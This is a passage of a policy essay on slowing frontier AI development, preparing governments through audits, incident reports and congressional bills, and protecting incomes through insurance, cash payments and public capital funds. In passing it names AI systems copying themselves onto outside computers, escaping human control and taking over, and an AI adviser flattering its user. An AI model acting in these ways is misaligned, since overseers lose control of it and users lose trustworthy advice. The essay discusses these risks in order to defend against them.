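Anthropic can't recover the help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. Suppose the new model would let them work 6% faster than the current one. The work they do in 42 days with the current model would have taken just under 40 days with the new one, so the delay sets them back about two and a half days. The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed, but this calculation shows how the answer can be so small.

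Two to three days is the right figure for how much the delay lengthens the disruptive interval, but it understates the delay's value for security. If Anthropic's staff need six weeks to protect the next model from thieves, they get all six weeks before that model exists. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that after such a public statement, someone inside the company would probably expose a sham.

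Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research into more capable AI. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout takeoff would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A waiting period slows progress more than the training delay because it applies to every model. Each model starts helping with research later, so the next one also arrives later.

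Amodei suggested that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. In an earlier essay he had hoped that pacing might buy "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock show in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that, in the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-day wait gains much less time than that, because researchers keep working with the previous AI, which is only slightly worse. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks that Anthropic's 14 days amount to slowing to 85 km/h.

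### Rules that slow everyone

Rules that bind every developer would remove the fear of falling behind, at least within one country. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, then set out four kinds of rule:

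- **A temporary pause.** Companies could keep serving customers but not make their best models more capable.
- **Limits on how companies use their chips.** For example, at least 70% of computing power would go to customers and 25% to safety research that companies publish, leaving 5% for everything else.
- **A limit on the AI that helps with AI research.** Companies could use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier.
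- **A maximum level of risk.** Outside assessors would judge each company's work against a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

A limit on risk would target what matters and let developers advance when they had good evidence of safety. But nobody can measure such a risk precisely, and computing power is much easier for an auditor to count. The example limit of 1% a month is also alarmingly loose, since it adds up to more than 11% a year.

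Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15% cap on the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They estimate that if it began in January 2027, it would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. That is the longest delay among the AI Futures Project's recent estimates:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
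| Starting one training run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | The intelligence explosion | about 1 year |

All four figures come from models of a process that hasn't happened yet, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact values. Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable.

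OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different limit, based on how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own scores. But the score doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Developers could also cheat by making a model worse at predicting text without making it much less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text worse and so appear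 weaker than it was.

American rules would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. Lifland still thinks making the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research first and then negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. The AI Futures Project's most ambitious plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

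### Bringing progress forward

The third way to lengthen the transition is to start it sooner. If AI improves as fast as possible while chips are scarce, fewer unused chips will be available when AI becomes able to improve itself, so the fastest period of change will be less extreme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument in 2023, when he wrote that shorter timelines would probably mean a slower takeoff.

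By the same reasoning, a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If developers stopped training larger models for two years while the total computing power of AI chips kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, they would restart with about 11 times as much. In the simplified version of Davidson's model, a tenfold increase lets AI do another fifth of all tasks. AI would gain that ability almost at once, although the world would have had two more years to prepare.

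A pause that also limited chip production would avoid most of this problem. Bringing progress forward also gives safety researchers and governments less time to prepare, because the whole transition starts sooner. It makes most sense if the supply of chips determines the speed of the final stage. If AI's own research determines the speed, earlier progress may bring the final stage forward without slowing it. Altman's argument also became much weaker when OpenAI and its partners announced plans in January 2025 to spend $500 billion on data centres, since a rapid expansion of computing power speeds up the stage he wanted to slow.

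Speeding up the use of AI is safer than speeding up its abilities. Larsen and Dean propose that companies move computing power from research to serving customers. In their example, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Hospitals, banks and government offices would get more of today's AI sooner, and stronger AI would arrive later. This would lengthen the disruptive interval by making it start earlier and end later, but it would also give criminals more powerful tools unless safeguards against misuse improved at the same time.

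## What governments need to do in advance

Governments could waste a lot of effort by preparing too early. If AI will soon be better than people at drafting laws, negotiating treaties and inventing defences, it may be sensible to leave most problems until then. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this kind of deferral "punting" in their Forethought paper. The argument for it is that if superintelligence doesn't do what people want, it will take over, and no other preparation will have mattered. If it does, people can ask it to solve everything else. On this view, governments should help to make AI safe and defer the rest.

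The argument assumes that the other problems will wait, and many of them won't.

### When deferral fails

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, it is worth preparing for a problem now if any of these is true:

- The problem will arrive before any AI that can solve it. For example, AI might badly distort public debate before anyone can use AI to protect it.
- The opportunity to act will close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many of them later build drone armies.
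- The remedy takes years. Superintelligent advisers might not make a treaty much quicker to negotiate, and officials who have never thought about AI can't catch up in a week.
- People will agree to a remedy only while nobody knows who will win.

The last condition is the least obvious. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning a race to superintelligence, and the winner will control all the world's resources. Both should prefer a deal that guarantees the loser 20%, because going from nothing to 20% matters much more than going from 80% to 100%. For example, if the value of a share is the square root of its percentage, 100% is worth 10, 80% is worth 8.9 and 20% is worth 4.5. Without the deal, each country can expect (10 + 0) / 2, or 5. With it, each can expect (8.9 + 4.5) / 2, or 6.7. Once one country has won, signing would reduce the value of its share from 10 to 8.9, so it has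 no reason to sign.

The weak point is enforcement, since a country strong enough to take everything could also break its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries might one day build automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty, but that technology would have to exist before the race was over.

Preventing a small group from using AI to seize control of a country meets all four conditions. AI could probably help people who already have some power seize the rest before it could take over by itself, so this danger may come first. If the group succeeded, it would control the superintelligence that everyone else had hoped would restore the balance. Laws against such a seizure take years to pass, and officials often stay in their posts for years. Today almost all Americans might agree that no one person should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer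 who would gain from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on their power. Governments and developers therefore need to decide soon what a military AI system should do if a president's order appears to violate the constitution.

Searching for new drugs by hand is the opposite case. Suppose a team of chemists finds three promising candidates a year, and in two years an AI system will start finding 300 a year. Doubling the team now would produce six extra candidates by then, which the AI system would match in about a week. A few patients might benefit sooner, but the money would almost certainly do more good elsewhere.

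The test applies to particular tasks, though, not to whole fields. AI can't quickly replace the clinics and trained staff that drug trials need, so a government that expects many more new drugs should start expanding both now.

Governments can also postpone some problems until AI can help solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a temporary agreement that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems, which would allow time to work out how to govern such settlement.

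### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that governments can't keep a dangerous AI ability out of circulation for long. Each new leading AI system tends to cost more than the last, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. An ability that at first needs a world-class computing cluster is often available on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

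MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs $90 million of computing to train today would need $10 million in two years and about $1 million in four. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land has enough in the soil. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people and would catch a smaller share of them.

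Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first AI system with a dangerous ability and the wide availability of that ability. During the buffer, governments know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more attention to adaptation, alongside efforts to change what AI systems can do, and the buffer gives adaptation a deadline.

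Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build and the buffer is eight months. To finish in time, a government has to start at least 16 months before any AI system has the ability.

Toner proposes gaining time by having forecasters warn earlier of an ability and developers wait longer before releasing the model openly. Building the defence faster would also help. The table shows what each measure adds in the invented example.

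| What changes | Warning before the ability appears | Buffer | Time to build | Months without the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Forecasters give six months' warning | 6 | 8 | 24 | 10 |
| Developers also delay open release by four months | 6 | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| The government also builds six months faster | 6 | 12 | 18 | 0 |

Toner doesn't estimate how long any real defence would take to build. Governments need those estimates to tell which projects are already late.

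The disruptive interval could shorten buffers. If other developers caught up with the leaders twice as fast, an eight-month buffer would shrink to four, and the government would have to start 20 months ahead. But if the leading company made most of its progress with secret methods, others might take longer to catch up, and the buffer could grow. Good security at AI companies therefore gives everyone building defences more time.

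### Defending software and public health

In cybersecurity, Toner suggests a large programme to teach operators of power grids, water systems and other essential services about the attacks they are likely to face, and help them change how they work. Governments could also pay for defensive tools built with the best AI available, so that widely used security software gains each new ability before attackers do. And they could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack.

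A buffer of this kind seems to have opened in cryptography. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the American government called for new encryption after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The warning has come before the ability has spread, as Toner's strategy requires. But the upgrade is slow, because each bank, hospital and ministry has to find everywhere it uses the old encryption and replace it without breaking anything.

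The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like, flag anything unusual and contain it before people notice. These systems are attractive because they act quickly, but false alarms are a problem. A system that checks a million events a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand raises 1,000 false alarms a day. Either someone has to investigate them, or the system has to be allowed to disconnect parts of a hospital network, for example, without human approval. An organisation needs time to tune such a system before it can rely on it.

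Toner only partly agrees with the view that whoever has the best AI can always defend against anything weaker, because a stronger model is useless to a water company that hasn't installed it.

Toner's suggestions for biological threats include:

- screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling access to other key materials and services
- developing treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine or broad-spectrum antiviral drugs
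- preparing factories to increase production of vaccines quickly
- stockpiling protective equipment
- expanding the systems that detect and track outbreaks

These defences are mostly physical and need years of groundwork, as the Covid vaccines did, so AI can't supply them at the last minute. They also help against natural pandemics, so they are a good investment even for a government that doubts AI will ever help a terrorist.

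Toner isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers both lists as sketches. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. Her evidence was OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. If that buffer lasted eight months, it ended before 2026.

The strategy is meant to counter people who misuse AI, and Toner is much less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. She also writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil.

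### Trigger points

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that people agree in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, so that the time for caution doesn't pass unnoticed. Their example is when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

This trigger is hard to measure. Suppose coding takes up half of researchers' hours and AI does 90% of the coding. AI has then automated 45% of their labour, just below the trigger. If AI also does a fifth of their other work, the total is 55%. A company that wanted to avoid the trigger could easily choose a way of counting that kept the total below it.

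The trigger may already have passed, if Cotra is right about how much faster Anthropic's researchers now work. Anthropic's own threshold is a similar trigger, and METR disagreed with the company about whether its models had reached it. An outside body with access to the company's data should therefore do the measuring.

The agreement also has to state what happens when AI reaches the trigger. It could require companies to report their rate of progress to the government every month or to let inspectors in. If the agreement didn't specify a response, reaching the trigger would lead only to an announcement and a debate about whether to act.

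### Incident reports and audits

A government can't respond to failures it never hears about, and in the US, states were the first to make AI companies report them. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish their safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours to report incidents. It covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation.

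That fine is at most 0.2% of revenue, so the threat to a company's reputation probably matters more than the money. The shorter deadline is an improvement, because if an AI system has copied itself onto outside computers, a report after 15 days may come too late to help.

Illinois has gone further, with a law that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. If AI can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, the audits will start after the point when they were most needed.

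The federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. In September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord in which the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors and have board committees review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord's text says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

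In December the companies added dates to their commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each promised to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting about compliance. This is much faster than any of the laws, but the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

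Two weeks before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations sent the Senate a letter asking for compulsory audits. They argued that voluntary openness extends only as far as companies allow. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment support their argument. However, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the technology industry group NetChoice warns that auditing and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. A law could reduce that risk by letting auditors see everything but publish only their conclusions.

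### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
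|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set binding safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

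The SAFE AI Act is the strongest proposal. Its evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. This would address a complaint in Lawfare that rules about release miss some of the most serious future risks, which may come from AI that companies use only internally. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and it would let the regulator require companies to keep people involved in AI research, in effect letting it ban fully automated research.

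If the bill became law in January 2027, its emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its other rules would start 18 months later, in July 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would not have the full system of evaluations that would show which models to halt.

Hiring evaluators is one task that a government can't defer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is only effective if the agency that carries it out has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Suppose five companies each release a new model every two months, and one team needs six weeks to test a model. Testing all 30 models would take 180 weeks of work a year, so the agency would need four teams. If AI research speeds up and releases come twice as often, it would need seven. The institute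 also suggests that, with only about five leading companies, having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

Congress can draft bills quickly, but passing them takes longer. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the original FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by mid-September. The current Congress ends in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

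The biggest change since the summer is that the new federal proposals leave state AI laws in place. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought an earlier draft was the best federal plan for AI safety yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Companies will reasonably complain about having to follow several sets of rules, but a single weak federal standard would remove existing protections. Sara Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, its one Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

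### AI for the government itself

Officials who can't use AI will struggle to regulate it or to keep up with anything it speeds up. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that purchasing rules and worries about confidential data made it hard for American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects to use the most powerful publicly available models. They recommend that governments revise or waive some of the rules, sign confidentiality agreements with AI companies before the next models arrive, and train staff now.

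Building a government's ability to use AI costs little and would be useful in almost any future, including one in which AI spreads slowly. But it could make the government dependent on the companies it regulates. An official deciding whether to halt a company's model shouldn't have to rely on that model for advice, so a government needs access to models from several developers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to build AI tools that forecast events, check arguments and advise on policy, and to use them widely before an intelligence explosion begins. The designs can improve as AI does, but people need time to learn whether to trust the tools. A ministry would need a record of a system's accuracy before an emergency, and could start one by asking the system and its own analysts for probabilities on the same 200 questions, such as whether a ceasefire will last until June. If events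 the system rates 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, officials will have a reason to rely on its forecasts in an emergency, but if they happen only 60% of the time, officials will know to discount its confidence.

An AI system's good record on questions with clear answers is less helpful for judging its advice about what a country should want. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust earned on such questions will extend to more controversial ones, but a system could forecast elections very well and still flatter the minister who uses it. They also doubt that officials will always take good advice, since politicians already choose human advisers partly for loyalty. Developers can help by deciding in advance how an AI adviser should behave, for instance that it should challenge a user's views and refuse to help a politician gain power at the public's expense.

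Even a few months' head start could be valuable when a few months might bring years' worth of ordinary progress. If people have already collected the data and written precise questions, a new model can start work when it arrives.

### The case against acting early

Rules written early may not suit later AI systems. A law written for systems that cost $100 million to train would miss an equally dangerous one that costs $10 million two years later. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organisation Fathom, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. That market would adapt faster than legislation, but if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, they will be tempted to pick lenient ones. Letting a regulator update technical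 standards without a new law would also solve much of the problem of outdated rules.

The harshest measures need the strongest evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses nuclear weapons to show how much effort such measures take. Limiting their spread has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement has been possible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Toner's argument about falling costs suggests that a permanent ban on dangerous AI abilities would take at least as much effort and work less well. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* likewise predicts that the defence against misuse will look more like fraud prevention than nuclear controls.

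Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025, because a president can renew it each year without a vote in Congress. A government could also use a power to halt AI models to reward its friends. The Lawfare essay criticises an approval process with unknown standards and contested legal authority, and suggests that approval might depend as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

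These are reasons to write the powers carefully and early. A halt could expire after 60 days unless Congress voted to extend it, and a company could have the right to a quick hearing before a judge. The law could require the Commerce Secretary to publish the reasons for a halt, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Both political parties are more likely to accept such limits while neither knows who will be in office when someone first uses the power.

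## Protecting incomes through the transition

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence letter about preparing the economy for AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They say it could put large numbers of people out of work and also greatly raise living standards. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

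The letter names no policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reports that the letter soon had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, and that the organisers got broad agreement by keeping it "tight and vague". Cowen signed even though he expects AI to add only about half a percentage point to growth. The economist John Cochrane objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and was glad that nobody had directed the development of the steam engine. This is a good objection to directing a technology but a weaker one to insuring people against its effects, because a government can decide how to support people who lose their jobs without knowing which jobs will go.

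The speed of job losses matters at least as much as their number. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI & Tech Brief* that Daron Acemoglu, a signatory and a well-known sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, thinks 10% job displacement within a decade is likely. Spread evenly, that is about 1.6 million American jobs a year, roughly as many as employers cut in an ordinary month. If the same losses came within two years, they would add almost 700,000 layoffs a month, about the same increase as at the worst point of the 2009 recession.

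### Who gains and who loses

The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, in which AI does 30% of all work by 2030, shows how AI could make a country much richer and still leave millions of people poorer. If total income without AI is 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. With AI, total income is about 132, but workers receive only 45% of it. As a group they still get about 60, while owners of capital get about 73.

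Pay also moves from one group of workers to another. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the total pay of cognitive workers falls by 31%, and that making up the loss would take about 9% of output, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined. That is about 12 on this scale, which implies the following split:

| | Without AI | Extreme scenario, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of cognitive workers | 38 | 26 |
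| Pay of all other workers | 22 | 33 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 73 |
| Total | 100 | 132 |

The 31% is an average. Cognitive workers who keep their jobs earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, while those who can't find another job lose all their pay.

### How much redistribution AI would require

The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the problem is smaller than the falling labour share suggests. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he calculates how far the share could fall over ten years without reducing workers' total pay. If output would have grown by 2% a year without AI and grows by 5% with it, it ends up 34% larger. The labour share can then fall from 60% to 60 / 1.34, or about 45%. With growth of 10%, it can fall to 28%. Tabarrok applies this to three stylised views of AI:

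| View | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed to protect workers' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few workers and adds little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of output |
| AI also creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | none |
| AI displaces three quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of output |

The calculation is right, but it depends heavily on growth. If the labour share fell to 45% and growth reached only 3%, workers would need a transfer of more than 9% of output. Tabarrok agrees that redistribution would be very difficult if AI cut the labour share without raising growth much.

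In Korinek and colleagues' model, if investors are slow to supply more capital in the extreme scenario, output rises by 21% instead of 32%, the labour share falls to 41%, and workers' total pay drops from 60 to 50 (with initial output set at 100). In another variant, AI replaces many workers but raises output by only 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain. Compensating workers could therefore be harder if AI raises output only a little.

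The total can also stay stable while its distribution changes. Tabarrok accepts this, but argues in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026) that the losses within labour are more manageable than they look. A retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain as a nurse if a young person becomes a nurse instead of an accountant. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an occupation could shrink by a quarter in a decade without layoffs. In the extreme scenario, however, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth in three and a half years. Retirements would account for less than half of that decline, even if employers hired no young people.

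Tabarrok also cites two precedents for large payments. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5% of output in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5% of its output when it abolished slavery. The British payment went to people with unusual influence over Parliament, so it is poor evidence that governments would do the same for laid-off office workers. The American benefits are more relevant, but they were temporary and less than a third of the 9%.

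Growth wouldn't automatically provide the money either. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates how US federal debt would change if AI added half a percentage point to annual productivity growth for 30 years. Debt would end up 39 percentage points below the official projection of 175% of output. But about 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, partly because pensions already being paid rise only with prices, and about two come from higher tax revenue. If the government raised benefits in line with other incomes, much of the improvement would disappear.

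### Unemployment insurance

Every rich country already has unemployment insurance, so governments can expand it faster than they can create a new program. American states typically replace about half of a worker's former pay, up to a cap, for up to 26 weeks. In the extreme scenario, about 20 million Americans would be unemployed. Paying each of them $25,000 a year would cost $500 billion, or about 1.6% of today's output. This is far less than 9% of output because the payments would replace only part of the pay of people without jobs and would not help workers whose wages fall.

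Payments can be set to increase or last longer automatically when unemployment rises, without a new law. This is especially useful if job losses come in bursts. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of recessions.

The United States automatically extends unemployment benefits when unemployment rises enough, but the rule suits an ordinary recession better than a lasting shock. Unemployment usually has to be both high and clearly above its level in the previous two years, so the extra weeks of benefits can stop while unemployment is still high. A trigger that depended only on the level of unemployment would fix this.

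Unemployment insurance also misses many of the people whom AI seems to be affecting first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were mostly hiring fewer young people in exposed jobs rather than laying them off, and a graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim. The insurance also doesn't help much if AI lowers wages instead of causing layoffs. When Korinek and colleagues let wages adjust freely in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers is only 2.6%, but their wages are 42% lower than they would have been without AI.

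### Wage insurance and retraining

When a laid-off worker takes a worse-paid job, wage insurance pays part of the difference for a fixed period. If it covers half the gap, someone who goes from $60,000 to $45,000 receives $7,500 a year. The payments encourage people to accept new work quickly.

The best American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half of their lost pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. They found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and that the programme roughly paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. An earlier Canadian trial was less encouraging. It randomly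 offered about half of its nearly 6,000 displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found full-time work within six months. The offer raised the share who did so by only about four percentage points.

Wage insurance would be a sensible response if Acemoglu's 10% figure is right. It would do less in the extreme scenario, where too few jobs are open to former office workers, and it wouldn't help a translator who keeps working for half the old rate.

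The evidence on retraining is mixed, and two studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance reached opposite conclusions. The research firm Mathematica matched participants with similar workers who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits, and found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year after losing their jobs. Hyman instead relied on the differences in how often government investigators approved applications, which made approval partly a matter of luck. By his estimate, approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because people who choose retraining may have worse prospects than those who don't.

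Programmes that train people for a particular industry have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that they raised earnings by 12% to 34%. These programmes select applicants carefully and work closely with employers. Some of the best train people for technical support jobs, which AI may be able to do before many more students finish the course. Training for electricians and nurses is a safer investment, but it takes years and needs teachers, who are already scarce.

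### Cash payments

Cash payments don't depend on anyone knowing which jobs AI will replace. OpenResearch, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the largest recent American trial of such payments. From 2020 to 2023 it gave 1,000 randomly chosen people on low incomes $1,000 a month, and gave another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Compared with the $50 group, the $1,000 group worked one to two hours a week less and earned roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year less. The lost earnings offset about a sixth of the extra $11,400 they received each year. They spent more on basic needs and on helping others, but the trial found little lasting improvement in their health or in the quality of their jobs.

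A modest payment of $12,000 a year doesn't make most people stop working, at least over three years. But it replaces only a tenth of a $120,000 professional salary. Giving it to each of about 270 million American adults would still cost $3.2 trillion a year, or 10% of output, before subtracting savings from any benefits it replaced.

A negative income tax costs less than paying everyone the full amount because the payment shrinks as income rises. If it guarantees $12,000 and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone with no earnings receives $12,000, someone earning $10,000 receives $7,000, and someone earning $24,000 receives nothing. *Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, used an automated method with multiple AI agents to assess 24 policies at levels of disruption from mild to the near-disappearance of human work. It recommends a negative income tax as the anchor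 of a "least regret" strategy. The choice is reasonable because the cost rises only if people's incomes fall, but automated scoring can't replace evidence from real payments. Payments may also come too late for laid-off workers, who need help right away, because tax authorities generally know only what people earned last year.

Trials on this scale can't show how an economy would respond if millions of people lost their jobs at once. OpenResearch's trial had a few thousand participants, too few to change rents, wages or taxes, and they knew that the money would stop. Most other workers still had jobs. Help for some jobseekers can also come at the expense of others. If a hundred people compete for ten vacancies, training some of them better only changes who gets hired. In France, Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied the share of young jobseekers who received intensive help across 235 local areas,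 and found that some of the gains came at the expense of jobseekers who didn't receive it.

The closest thing to an economy-wide test of cash payments took place in rural Kenya, where a charity gave more than 10,000 poor households about $1,000 each. At its peak the money equalled more than 15% of the local economy. Dennis Egger and colleagues found that neighbours who received nothing also became better off and that prices rose by only about 0.1%. This is good evidence that large payments needn't cause inflation where workers and shops have spare capacity. But the money came from abroad, so nobody in the area was taxed to fund it.

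### Owning a share of the capital

If most of the gains go to the owners of capital, a direct remedy is to make more people owners. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* explains why inequality might otherwise keep growing. In the past, extra tools were of little use without extra workers, so investment made workers more valuable and limited what the rich could gain by saving. That limit disappears if machines can also do the workers' part.

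Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part-time. This is better evidence than a short trial because the payments are permanent and statewide, although they are small.

To replace lost wages by paying out 9% of output each year, a fund earning a 4% return would need assets worth 225% of output. A government that saved 1% of output a year for ten years would have a fund worth about 12% of output, which could pay out only about half a percent a year. The government could build the fund faster by taking shares in companies, either as a tax or in exchange for public land and power. These shares would rise in value as wages fell in the extreme scenario, and the public would have given up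 little if AI did badly.

Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares proposals for sharing such gains universally. One important difference is whether people receive an income or the assets themselves. A future government can stop a payment more easily than it can confiscate everyone's shares, and shares may also carry votes. That matters if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people lose influence once the economy no longer needs their work. But people can sell their shares in a bad year, and those with the least money will be under the most pressure to sell.

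### Taxes on capital, consumption and AI use

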